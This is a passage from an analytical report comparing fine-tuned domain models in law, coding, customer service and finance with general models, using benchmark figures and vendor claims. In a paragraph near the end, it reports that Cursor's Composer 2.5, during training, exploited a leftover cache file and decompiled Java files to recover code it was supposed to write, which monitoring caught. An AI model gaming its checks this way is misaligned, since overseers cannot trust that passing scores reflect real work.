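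The choice of settings also affected the company's first published results, in July 2026. Thomson led on PRBench's hard legal questions with 35.2%, but LawNext pointed out that Thomson had used extra computation while GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning mode off. In the later technical report, Thomson scored 31.6% with a single answer and Opus 4.8 scored 31.5%. Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters told LawNext that the extra computation had raised Thomson's average across all tests by only 0.2 points.

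### Separating training from access to Westlaw

Thomson's citations looked much better than those of general models when only Thomson could search Westlaw. For the August launch, Thomson Reuters ran a fairer comparison with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered the company's research questions once with web search only and once with Thomson Reuters content.

Andrew Bean, who runs Thomson's evaluations, told LawNext that with web search only, the company was "certainly not the leader yet". *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts it roughly 15 points behind both rivals on the factuality of its citations in that setting. With the company's content, Thomson narrowly beat both on factuality and completeness. Bean attributes the improvement to training the model on the tools it would later use. That is plausible, but it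 also means the model's learning may not carry over to other companies' tools.

Chen and colleagues give scores for more models, all with access to the legal databases. They used 53 legal questions, and graders measured completeness against a list of points that a good answer should contain:

| Model | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Snowdon | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
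| Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Thomson wrote more complete legal reports than Qwen, the model before any of this training, but its citations were slightly less reliable. The researchers highlight a rise in factuality from 0.71 to 0.83, but they measure it from Snowdon, the model after the first stage, so the later training mostly restored factuality lost in that stage. Thomson also beat Qwen on completeness in tax, 0.75 to 0.63, but its factuality was lower, at 0.80 against 0.83.

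The four general models from API providers scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on factuality when they had access to the databases, while the general models that searched the web in the company's earlier test scored below 0.7. Database access therefore explains most of Thomson's apparent lead in citations. By these measures, a firm that could connect Opus 4.8 to Westlaw would get research reports at least as good as Thomson's.

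### How much the archive contributed

Thomson's five-point legal gain came from all of its training combined, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain depended on the company's private text. The most relevant evidence is the merging experiment described earlier, in which the researchers tried four learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters), four amounts of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and a range of merging ratios. The best versions beat the one without continued pre-training.

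Chen and colleagues report this result only in standardised units, which measure how far a version stands above or below the average of the versions tested. They didn't publish enough to convert it into points on the legal tests. The experiment also can't isolate the value of private text. Two-thirds of the training mixture came from the archive or from rewritten archive documents, but the archive includes court opinions and statutes, many of which are public. A version trained only on public legal text would have been a useful comparison. The version without continued pre-training still learned from the archive later, because the researchers generated many of its preference examples from the company's documents.

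Another experiment varied the mixture of preference examples. Models trained on a larger share of synthetic document-review tasks tended to do better at questions about documents (a correlation of 0.68). A larger share of material from a legal encyclopedia was associated with better factuality (0.42), but a larger share from a law dictionary was associated with worse contract understanding (−0.51). The researchers chose to show the strongest correlations, so some could be due to chance, but the results suggest that more proprietary text isn't always better.

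Practising research had a clearer effect. In a test on 45 questions, reinforcement learning on complete research projects raised factuality from 0.62 to 0.80 and completeness from 0.71 to 0.79, compared with the same model just before that training. The model could look up the private text during these projects, so it didn't have to memorise it. Thomson Reuters had to supply search tools, and experts who could write realistic questions and say what a good answer contains.

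Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has used less than 10% of its content so far and presents the rest as room for improvement. Using the rest may bring further gains, but they will probably be smaller per token because the researchers chose the most useful documents first.

### What lawyers preferred

Chen and colleagues also had 35 attorney editors compare Thomson's answers with those of five general models, without telling them which model wrote which. The editors wrote their own questions, 2,009 about law and 1,026 about other subjects. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answers 54–64% of the time and the other model's 26–33% of the time, depending on the model. The results were closer on other subjects. For example, Thomson won 43% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Terra and lost 40%.

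Thomson's legal and news databases don't seem to explain its lead over rivals that had web search. When the researchers removed its tools and detailed instructions, the editors liked its legal answers about as much, preferring the full system 41% of the time and the bare model 40%. A version with news search alone did much worse, losing to the full system by 57% to 24%, perhaps because searching the news for legal answers misled the model.

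In separate ratings, the editors scored Thomson's legal answers 5.1 to 9.5 points higher than its rivals' for completeness and 5.7 to 9.1 points higher for usefulness. Ratings for legal soundness were much closer, from 1.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Jonathan Choi, a law professor who tried the model, similarly said in a statement that Thomson Reuters gave to LawNext that Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude all answered his corporate tax questions correctly, but that he preferred Thomson's answers, partly for their links to treatises.

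Fuller answers help a busy lawyer. But instructions can also make a model's answers fuller, and the researchers didn't include the untrained Qwen in the comparison, so it's unclear how much of the preference is due to training.

### Harvey's GLM-5.1 model

Harvey and Applied Compute used reinforcement learning to train GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, on LAB tasks. They tested the model before and after this training, in the same harness, on 180 tasks they had kept out of training.

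Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the rubric pass rate rose from 0.853 to 0.913, which put the model ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at their highest reasoning settings. The all-pass rate rose from 0.059 to 0.126, ahead of GPT-5.5 but still behind Opus 4.8. That is an increase from about 11 of the 180 tasks to about 23, so the model still missed at least one criterion in about seven of every eight documents. By the same calculation as for Narwhal, the 95% interval around the 6.7-point gain runs from roughly 1 point to 13.

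Applied Compute attributes most of the improvement to better use of tools and better reasoning about the source documents; legal knowledge contributed little. Applied Compute found that, of the about 1,500 criteria the untrained model had failed, the trained model met 243 because it used exact figures where the untrained model had rounded or miscalculated. The trained model met another 185 because it reliably saved a finished document, and 70 because it no longer invented findings that weren't in the files.

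One task asked for a memo on a proposed acquisition. The untrained model loaded more than 200,000 characters from a single spreadsheet, had trouble creating the memo, and then looked for it in the wrong folder. It met 6% of the criteria. The trained model searched for specific phrases and used the document tool correctly. It met 80% of the criteria with fewer than half as many tool calls.

General models can learn these habits too. Many improved when Applied Compute gave them a better harness, with clearer descriptions of the tools and reminders to produce the document. GLM-5.1 hardly improved until Applied Compute trained it. Because Harvey has published LAB, an API provider could also train its next model on similar tasks without any law firm's files.

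### Tenet

Harvey's later model, Tenet, started from Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model. Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 task environments, each with a request, a set of client documents and a grading rubric. Harvey scored each attempt on the share of rubric criteria it met and the number of legal issues it resolved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion. Harvey also favoured attempts that used fewer tokens.

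Tenet's all-pass rate on LAB was 9 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's. Harvey describes this as almost twice as many completed tasks, which would put the rates at roughly 10% for Kimi K3 and 19% for Tenet. Tenet came second on LAB among the models Harvey compared. However, Harvey ran Tenet's test itself and took Kimi K3's score from the testing company Vals AI, so some of the gain could come from differences between the two test set-ups.

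On LAB: Contracts, a related test of drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, Harvey reports the best score of any model it tested, a gain of 2 percentage points over Kimi K3. That is a difference of one task out of 50.

Tenet also beat Kimi K3 on two outside tests of legal work, Redline Bench and the legal part of APEX Agents, neither of which Harvey used in training. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with LAB's grader. But the harness accounts for part of the APEX Agents result, because Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness and compared it with published scores for other models. Kimi K3's score rises from 58.8% to 67.5% in Harvey's harness without any further training.

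On PRBench's hard questions, which test professional reasoning without a folder of documents to work through, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 36.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Harvey says Tenet maintained its performance on tests of textbook legal knowledge but doesn't claim it improved. Like GLM-5.1, Tenet seems to have become better at carrying out legal tasks without learning much more law.

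### Filling in tables from documents

Harvey's clearest advantage over general models is on a narrow task. Its Review Table product lets a lawyer ask the same questions about up to 10,000 documents, such as when each contract ends and whether the client may transfer it. The product puts the answers in a table, and each answer needs a citation to the passage that supports it.

Harvey and Applied Compute trained GLM-5.2 to fill tables with cited answers to questions about documents, using synthetic and public data and the same harness customers use. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on answer quality and 12.1 points higher on citation quality than the strongest other models in Harvey's test, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. It learned to leave a question unanswered when it didn't apply to a document, and to cite one precise passage instead of several loosely related ones.

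The task suits training because every cell needs the same kind of answer, graders can check citations fairly easily, and customers fill so many cells that a lower price matters. Harvey also decided what counted as a good citation and rewarded the model for producing it, whereas the general models had only their instructions. That makes the comparison a little unfair as a test of ability, but a customer who wants exactly those citations still gets a better product.

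Harvey's work on reviewing the documents of a company for sale, described earlier, may be a similar case. No general model or ready-made coding agent that Harvey tested met more than 43.8% of the criteria, well below the trained GLM-5.2. But Harvey doesn't report how the best general models would do in the harness it built for GLM-5.2. With that harness, GLM-5.2 beat them even before training.

### Gains over the starting model and over the best general model

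The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Here are the differences in percentage points, where the companies published enough to calculate them:

| Model and test | Compared with its starting model | Compared with the best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson, legal average | +5.1 | +0.1 |
| Thomson, LAB rubric pass rate | +15.1 | −1.2 |
| Thomson, legal research reports | +1.6 | −1.9 |
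| GLM-5.1, LAB rubric pass rate | +6.0 | ahead |
| GLM-5.1, LAB all-pass rate | +6.7 | behind |
| Tenet, LAB all-pass rate | +9 | second place overall |
| Table model, citation quality | not given | +12.1 |

The first column measures how much training improved a model. The second is more useful to a law firm choosing what to buy, because the firm's alternative to a trained model is renting Opus 4.8 or its successor, not using an untrained Qwen. By that measure, training produced a large gain in quality only on the table task. On the other tasks, its main advantage is that a company can get close to the quality of the best general models with a model that it controls and that costs less to run.

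### What the results say about private client data

None of these models was trained on a law firm's files. Harvey used synthetic documents, public legal material and work by paid experts, but no customer data. Its other results, like the document-review result discussed earlier, therefore support training on legal tasks but not training on clients' private records. If anything, they weaken the case for using such records, because Harvey got good results without them.

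Thomson Reuters didn't use customer data either, as Hron told LawNext. Much of its archive is private, but professional editors wrote, checked and organised that material for sale. A law firm's old emails and draft contracts, or an insurer's claim files, are much messier and may improve a model less.

A firm could measure the gain from its own data by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one also trains on the firm's past matters, and then testing both on new matters with the same search tools. Such a test may soon be possible. Hron says Thomson Reuters has begun talking to large law firms and corporations about direct access to its Thomson model, and that some of the firms want to train it further on their own data.

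## How large have the gains been in coding, customer service and other work?

Outside law, training has also produced much larger gains over base models than over the best general models. Cursor's latest coding model scores nearly twice as high as its base model on Cursor's own test but still trails the leading general models. Intercom's customer service model beat the general models it was compared with by about 2 percentage points. Both companies say their models cost much less to run. Newer versions have since replaced all the general models in these comparisons.

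### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI agent reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. In March 2026 the company described Composer 2, a model it had trained from Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot and has about a trillion parameters.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two main stages. The first was continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and well designed, and penalised bad habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also subtracted a penalty for effort:

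penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, an amount that shrinks as x grows. The penalty for an unnecessary step is therefore large on a quick fix and small on a job that takes hundreds of steps, so the model learns to be brief when the task is easy.

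Cursor ran these tests in its own harness, and the scores are percentages:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 76.8 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters. In one task, a programmer complains that a job reports failure even though its retries succeeded, and the model has to find the cause in the code and in logs full of irrelevant warnings. The other two tests are public. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bug fixes in open-source projects, usually of 7 to 10 lines with a much longer description, and Terminal-Bench consists of jobs done through a command line.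 CursorBench is probably the most realistic of the three, but also the most similar to Composer's training.

Part of the gain came from the model learning to use Cursor's tools. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, nearly the same as Composer 2, but Kimi scored only 65.1% in Cursor's harness. GLM-5, another open-weight model, scored 6 points lower in that harness than its maker reports, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 2 points lower. So on this test, training mostly recovered the points Kimi had lost by moving to unfamiliar software. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 11 points higher than Moonshot's own figure for Kimi (50.8%), which suggests that training also made the model better at the work itself.

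Cursor has some evidence that both stages helped. It gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code after pre-training earned more reward. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, the share of tasks it could solve at least once in several attempts rose along with its average score. That share fell in Verma's much smaller experiments, so reinforcement learning may create more new ability at larger scale.

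In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained from the same Kimi K2.5 but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. To make some of these, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it until the program's tests passed again. Cursor published these results on CursorBench 3.1, a harder version that adds planning, code review and questions about large codebases. Each general model is shown at its highest effort setting:

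| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Opus 4.8 | 63.8% | $7.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Fable 5 | 72.9% | $18.02 |

Composer 2.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost. That saving is the best argument for the model, but it depends partly on Cursor's pricing. Kimi K2.5 cost more per task than Composer 2.5 despite using fewer tokens, because the costs are based on list prices and Cursor sets Composer's. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that customers get a faster variant by default, at six times the price for input and output tokens. If the table uses the standard price, the default version would cost between $1.40 and $3.30 per task, depending on how much of the input is cached. GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored 59.2% for $2.22.

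Cursor reports that, on other tests, Composer 2.5 was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual but 13 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (69.3% against 82.7%). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on both cost and time per task. This outside test supports Cursor's main claim that the model is nearly as good as the leaders and much cheaper.

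The contribution of private data is less clear. The same article lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed, and many of the tasks that Cursor describes are synthetic. Cursor's usage logs went into a later model, Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering how programmers work with agents and how agents use software. Cursor has some of the best private data in software, but it chose to put that data into a general model, meant for finance and legal work as well as code. Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.7, scored 46.3% on the still harder CursorBench 4.0, between GPT-5.6 Sol (41.7%) and Fable 5.1 (51.8%), as Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports. It also scored 19.6% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where Fable 5.1 scored 6.7%. Harvey's specialised Tenet completed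 about as many tasks as Grok 4.7, though perhaps with a different grader.

### Intercom's Apex

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. In March 2026, Intercom replaced Claude Sonnet 4, the general model that had been writing Fin's answers, with its own Apex 1.0 for nearly all English chats and emails. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) doesn't name Apex's base model, but credits the result to evaluations based on billions of data points from customer service conversations handled by people and by Fin.

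Intercom's main measure is the resolution rate, the share of customers' issues that the agent settles without a human. According to company figures in VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. The "2.8% higher resolution rate" on Intercom's Fin pages appears to be Apex's 2-point lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 expressed as a ratio (73.1 ÷ 71.1 = 1.028).

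This is one of the better comparisons available. According to Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*, the company compared models in production over six months, so the questions came from real customers. If every model also used Fin's search system and instructions, the 2-point difference is a training gain in the sense used earlier. Chance is an unlikely explanation at Intercom's scale, because if each model handled 100,000 conversations, the 95% interval around the difference would be about 0.4 points either way. But Intercom chose Opus 4.5 for the comparison, while Cursor's report from the same month already included the newer Opus 4.6.

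Fin handles about two million conversations a week, so a two-point gain could mean 40,000 fewer a week for human staff to take over. Intercom also says that Apex is faster and far cheaper than the general models, and that it invents facts 65% less often than Sonnet 4. Apex replaced Sonnet 4, which was not the best model available, so the 65% figure reflects the upgrade Intercom's customers got more than the effect of training.

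Intercom's most striking example is a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Here too, some of the gain would probably have come from switching to a newer general model. Intercom says it had never seen such a large jump from a single improvement, so other customers will probably gain less.

Fin had already improved a great deal before Apex, while general models wrote its answers. Anthropic once reported a resolution rate of 51% for Fin running on Claude "out of the box", and the average had reached 66% by the time Intercom announced Fin 3. The two rates may not cover the same customers or use the same definition. Intercom had also begun replacing some of Fin's supporting models with its own, so part of the 15-point rise may be due to training. The rest came from better general models and better software around them.

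Resolution rates can also mislead, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat can look much like one who got an answer. A model trained on past outcomes could learn to produce more of both. On its Fin pages, Intercom reports that its next version, Apex 2.0, has 8.6% more "confirmed resolutions" and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Counting only cases in which the customer confirms that the problem is solved would also make comparisons between Apex and general models more convincing.

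### Online shops, security and server data

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built Valley3 for online shopping, which requires a model to understand product listings, livestreams and complaints. *Valley3* (2026) compares it with open-weight Qwen3 models. On ByteDance's own test of product understanding, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.7, against 64.6 for a Qwen model of the same size and 69.7 for one four times larger. The 32-billion-parameter version of Valley3 scored 77.2, so after training the extra size made little difference on this task. A company could use the smaller version and save most of the running cost.

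The gains were smaller elsewhere. On ByteDance's test of after-sales service, the 8-billion-parameter version scored about 3 points higher than its Qwen counterpart. On public e-commerce tests, the larger version improved consistently, but the smaller one did no better than Qwen overall. As with Composer, the model gained most on its developer's own tests. That may be because ByteDance's tests are closer to its business, which is what a company should care about, or because they are closer to the training data. The main results don't include a leading general model from an API provider, so they don't show whether renting one would have worked as well.

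Cisco's security model is weaker evidence for the value of private data, because Cisco drew most of the training text from the public web. In 2025 the company continued pre-training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on cybersecurity material. The resulting model matched GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times its size, on some security tasks. That is a good result for a security team that has to run everything on its own machines, but both of those models were well short of the best available even then.

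Datadog's experience is more favourable to private data. The company monitors other firms' servers and software, and it trained a model to forecast the measurements it collects, such as memory use and response times. The model did better when Datadog left public datasets out of its training. Public datasets of this kind tend to cover subjects like weather and electricity demand, which may behave quite differently from a server that is about to crash. The result doesn't apply directly to language models, because they need to read and follow instructions. A company that left all general text out of a language model's further training would risk the forgetting described earlier.

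### Classification and extraction

Small fine-tuned models have done best on narrow, repetitive tasks, such as sorting messages into categories or pulling dates out of contracts. The best-known study is *LoRA Land* (2024), by Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning. Its researchers used LoRA to fine-tune ten small models on each of 31 tasks, producing 310 models. On average, these scored 34 points higher than their base models and 10 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 still did better on broader tasks such as writing code.

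That result is now mainly of historical interest. General models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and the researchers gave GPT-4 only simple prompts, without the detailed instructions and dozens of examples that a company would use today. Someone should repeat the study using current models for both the fine-tuned and the general system.

The more recent evidence comes from single tasks, such as Harvey's work on filling in tables. Bridgewater's model for sorting financial documents beat a GPT model, according to PYMNTS. In content moderation, Reddit trained a model with Nova Forge, an Amazon service. Rosa Català of Reddit reported that precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, rose by 26 percentage points while missed threats fell by 25%. A model can raise precision by flagging fewer posts, or miss fewer threats by flagging more, so improving both suggests that it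 got better at telling which posts break the rules. A comparison with a current general model, given Reddit's rules and some labelled examples, would make these figures more informative.

Amazon has published guidance on moderation both with and without training. It uses a measure called F1, which is high only if a model both flags the right posts and misses few of the wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

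The earlier guidance, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova*, reports that fine-tuning raised F1 by an average of 7.3% over the plain Nova Lite model on three benchmarks, with gains from 4.2% to 9.2%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model catches. AWS News' *Prompting Amazon Nova 2 for content moderation* (May 2026) shows how to do the job with a prompt alone. It reports that Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite averaged 75.7% on three public benchmarks, more than any competing model in the test.

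Amazon earns money whether customers prompt its models or train them, so its advice is less one-sided than most. In HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Prompting Amazon Nova 2 for content moderation*, it argues for prompting because rules are easier to change that way. A website that bans a new kind of scam can add a sentence to its prompt that afternoon, but a trained model needs new examples and another round of training. Public benchmarks understate the case for training in one respect, because they use standard categories of harm, while a site like Reddit can also train on years of decisions about borderline posts that nobody has turned into a written rule.

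### How vendor reports bias the results

Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell the trained model or the service used to train it. Even if every number is reported accurately, the published gains will be too high on average. Suppose many companies train models that are no better than a general model, and each measures the difference with a standard error of 5 points, a little less than in C3 AI's test of Narwhal. About half will measure a gain by luck. If only those companies publish, the average published gain will be 4 points. If one company tests ten such models and announces only the best result, it can expect to report a gain of nearly 8 points.

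Luck of this kind could explain a fair number of the small gains on small tests. It can't explain Composer 2's 25-point lead over Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's test, and Intercom has enough conversations to measure a 2-point difference reliably. In those cases the choice of test and comparison model matters more, and when a company can truthfully advertise either of two results, most will pick the larger. Composer 2's lead over Kimi falls to less than 1 point on SWE-bench Multilingual if Moonshot's own score is the baseline.

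Another problem with tests built from a company's own files is that the files can end up in the training data. An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed the mistake and left that test out of the announcement. Few vendors are as open as Cursor, which also publishes scores for general models that beat its own.

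Failures are much harder to find. Companies have little reason to write about fine-tuning projects they abandoned for a prompt, and vendors have a good reason not to. The published null results are mostly single rows in reports on successful models, such as the small Valley3 model's results on public tests and Tenet's negligible gain on professional reasoning. The outright failure of OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which stopped searching after its training, is public because somebody else tested it. Nobody knows how many corporate projects failed, so the published cases show what training can achieve but not what a typical company should expect.

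### Tasks that gain the most

The largest gains come on tasks that general models have had little chance to learn from public data. C3 AI's private programming language is the clearest example, and Cursor's tools and ByteDance's product listings are milder ones. General models still struggle with unfamiliar company code. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best of eight combinations of model and harness, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts at tasks from private codebases. The test used only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each per combination, so a different ten could give quite a different score. It also shows room for improvement without showing that fine-tuning would help. A model might fail because it doesn't know a company's billing rules, which good documentation could fix without any training.

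High volume provides examples to learn from and makes a small improvement valuable. A business that gets fifty questions a week would benefit little from Intercom's 2-point gain, and would struggle to tell whether it had achieved one.

Reinforcement learning has a reliable grader when answers can be checked, for example by running a program's tests or seeing whether a citation supports a claim. But models can pass even good checks without doing the intended work, so training has to be monitored. When Composer 2.5 was being trained to rebuild deleted features, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the missing code had looked like. In another task, it decompiled Java files to recover code it was supposed to write. Cursor caught both with monitoring software, but a company with a small team might have noticed only that the score was rising.

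Training also works better when the task keeps the same form. Composer uses the same tools in every session, and Harvey's table model fills in the same kind of cell thousands of times. If the tools or rules change every month, training keeps preparing the model for an outdated version of the task.

These four features often occur together, but not always. An insurer that sorts 5,000 photographs of damaged cars a day by the type of repair needed has all four: the photographs are private and numerous, each answer can be checked against a later garage invoice, and the list of repairs is fixed. Its disputes over whether a policy covers a flood are just as private, but there may be only a few hundred a year, each with different wording and facts. Experts may also disagree about the right answer, even after a court has ruled. The insurer would probably do better to train a model for the photographs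 and use a general model with good search for the disputes.

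## How long does a fine-tuned model stay ahead of general models?

Specialised models have usually lost their lead when a better general model came out. In 2023, this took less than a year in finance and medicine. Companies now start from much stronger open-weight models, but on broad professional work a lead still seems to last a few months at best. A company can try to renew its lead by fine-tuning each better open-weight model as it comes out. Whether that works depends on how much fine-tuning improves the model, how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and how quickly the company can repeat the fine-tuning.

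### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. About 51% of its training text was financial, such as company filings, press releases and news, and the rest was general. The model beat three open models, with up to 176 billion parameters, on four of five public financial tests. It averaged 62.5 across the five, while the best of the others averaged 54.4.

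They didn't test GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran GPT-4 on the same five tests. They also listed the scores of small models that researchers had trained for one task each:

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
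| Questions about earnings reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment in news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment in news and social media posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

BloombergGPT isn't public, so Li and colleagues copied its scores from Bloomberg's paper. The test questions weren't always identical, and the headline test had six categories in one study and nine in the other. The 4-point difference on headlines means little for that reason, but a 33-point difference on earnings reports is too large to be explained by mismatched tests.

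Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 won because it was larger, and the difference in training computation supports this. Bloomberg trained its model on 512 chips for about 53 days at 102 trillion operations per second each, or about 2.4 × 10²³ operations in total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 90 times as many.

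More than 80% of BloombergGPT's financial training text came from the web, and Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of all the training text. OpenAI could have collected much of the same material, so BloombergGPT is a poor test of what private data can do. It is still a good example of what happens to a specialised model that starts from a weak base.

GPT-4's lead over the small single-task models was largest on earnings reports, where a model has to find figures in a table and calculate with them. On headlines and names, where the task is to assign labels from a fixed set, small trained models beat both large models. General models seem much less likely to overtake a specialised model on tasks like these just by getting better at reasoning.

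A specialised model can also fall behind because its knowledge goes out of date. BloombergGPT's financial training data ended in July 2022, and *FinGPT* (2023) warned that such a model quickly becomes outdated in a fast-moving market and is expensive to retrain.

### Medprompt

Researchers beat a specialised medical model by giving a general model a better prompt. Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on medical material, and it scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when its prompt included five worked examples. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without further training. Nearly all of these researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

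Their method, Medprompt, has four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a large set of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps only the questions it got right.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time.
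4. The most common answer becomes the final one.

Written reasoning added the most, about 3.4 points, while the choice of examples and the repeated answers added about 2.2 points each. GPT-4 did better with explanations it wrote itself (86.9%) than with those clinicians wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%). Medprompt's 3.7-point lead has a 95% interval of about 1 to 6 points, by the method used earlier for Narwhal, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

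This doesn't show that training has no value, because Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are different models and nobody in the study fine-tuned GPT-4 for comparison. Medprompt also relied on labelled practice questions, which it searched rather than trained on. A hospital with its own labelled cases could use them in the same way. Nori and colleagues also caution that a high exam score doesn't show that a model is useful in medical practice.

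Medprompt's lead didn't last either. Med-Gemini, a fine-tuned Google model with web search, reached 91.1% on MedQA in 2024. In September of that year OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained to reason before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, and that giving it five examples, one of Medprompt's techniques, lowered its score. It also scored 98.2% on questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, so it probably hadn't just memorised the answers. An elaborate prompt can go out of date as quickly as a fine-tuned model, but discarding it wastes much less money.

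### Thomson's seven months

Thomson Reuters started from a much better position than Bloomberg had, because its base model, Qwen3.5, was already a strong general model. Chen and colleagues judge that Qwen3.5 was broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025, which were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. After training, Thomson's average score across all their tests was higher than those of several newer models. The latest of these, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026, so Chen and colleagues say that their training matched up to seven months of progress by the leading AI companies.

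The starting date is uncertain because the main comparison leaves out all three November models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, a hosted version of the same Qwen model scores 146, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 score about 150, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153. But Qwen's uncertainty range is 143 to 153, so Chen and colleagues could be right.

The end date is a bigger problem, because newer models don't always score higher than older ones on the researchers' average. Sonnet 5 scored 75.7, slightly less than Sonnet 4.6 (76.0), which Anthropic had released in February. Beating Sonnet 5 is therefore weak evidence of how many months Thomson gained. Part of Thomson's rise also came from the political neutrality test discussed earlier, which has little to do with general progress. For these reasons, "up to seven months" is best treated as an upper limit.

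Even if the figure is right, it measures how far Thomson improved on Qwen3.5, not how long it will stay ahead of its competitors. If Thomson matched June's general models when it came out in August 2026, it was already two months behind. In law, its average was about the same as those of Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 without further training, so it had hardly any lead. A company that wants a lasting advantage in quality needs a larger gain from training, or a shorter wait between the release of the base model and the release of its own model.

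### The legal leaderboard of October 2026

The testing company Vals AI gives a more recent picture of what general models can do in law. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. These are some of the scores from 30 October 2026:

| Model | Tasks completed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% |
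| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 93.7% |
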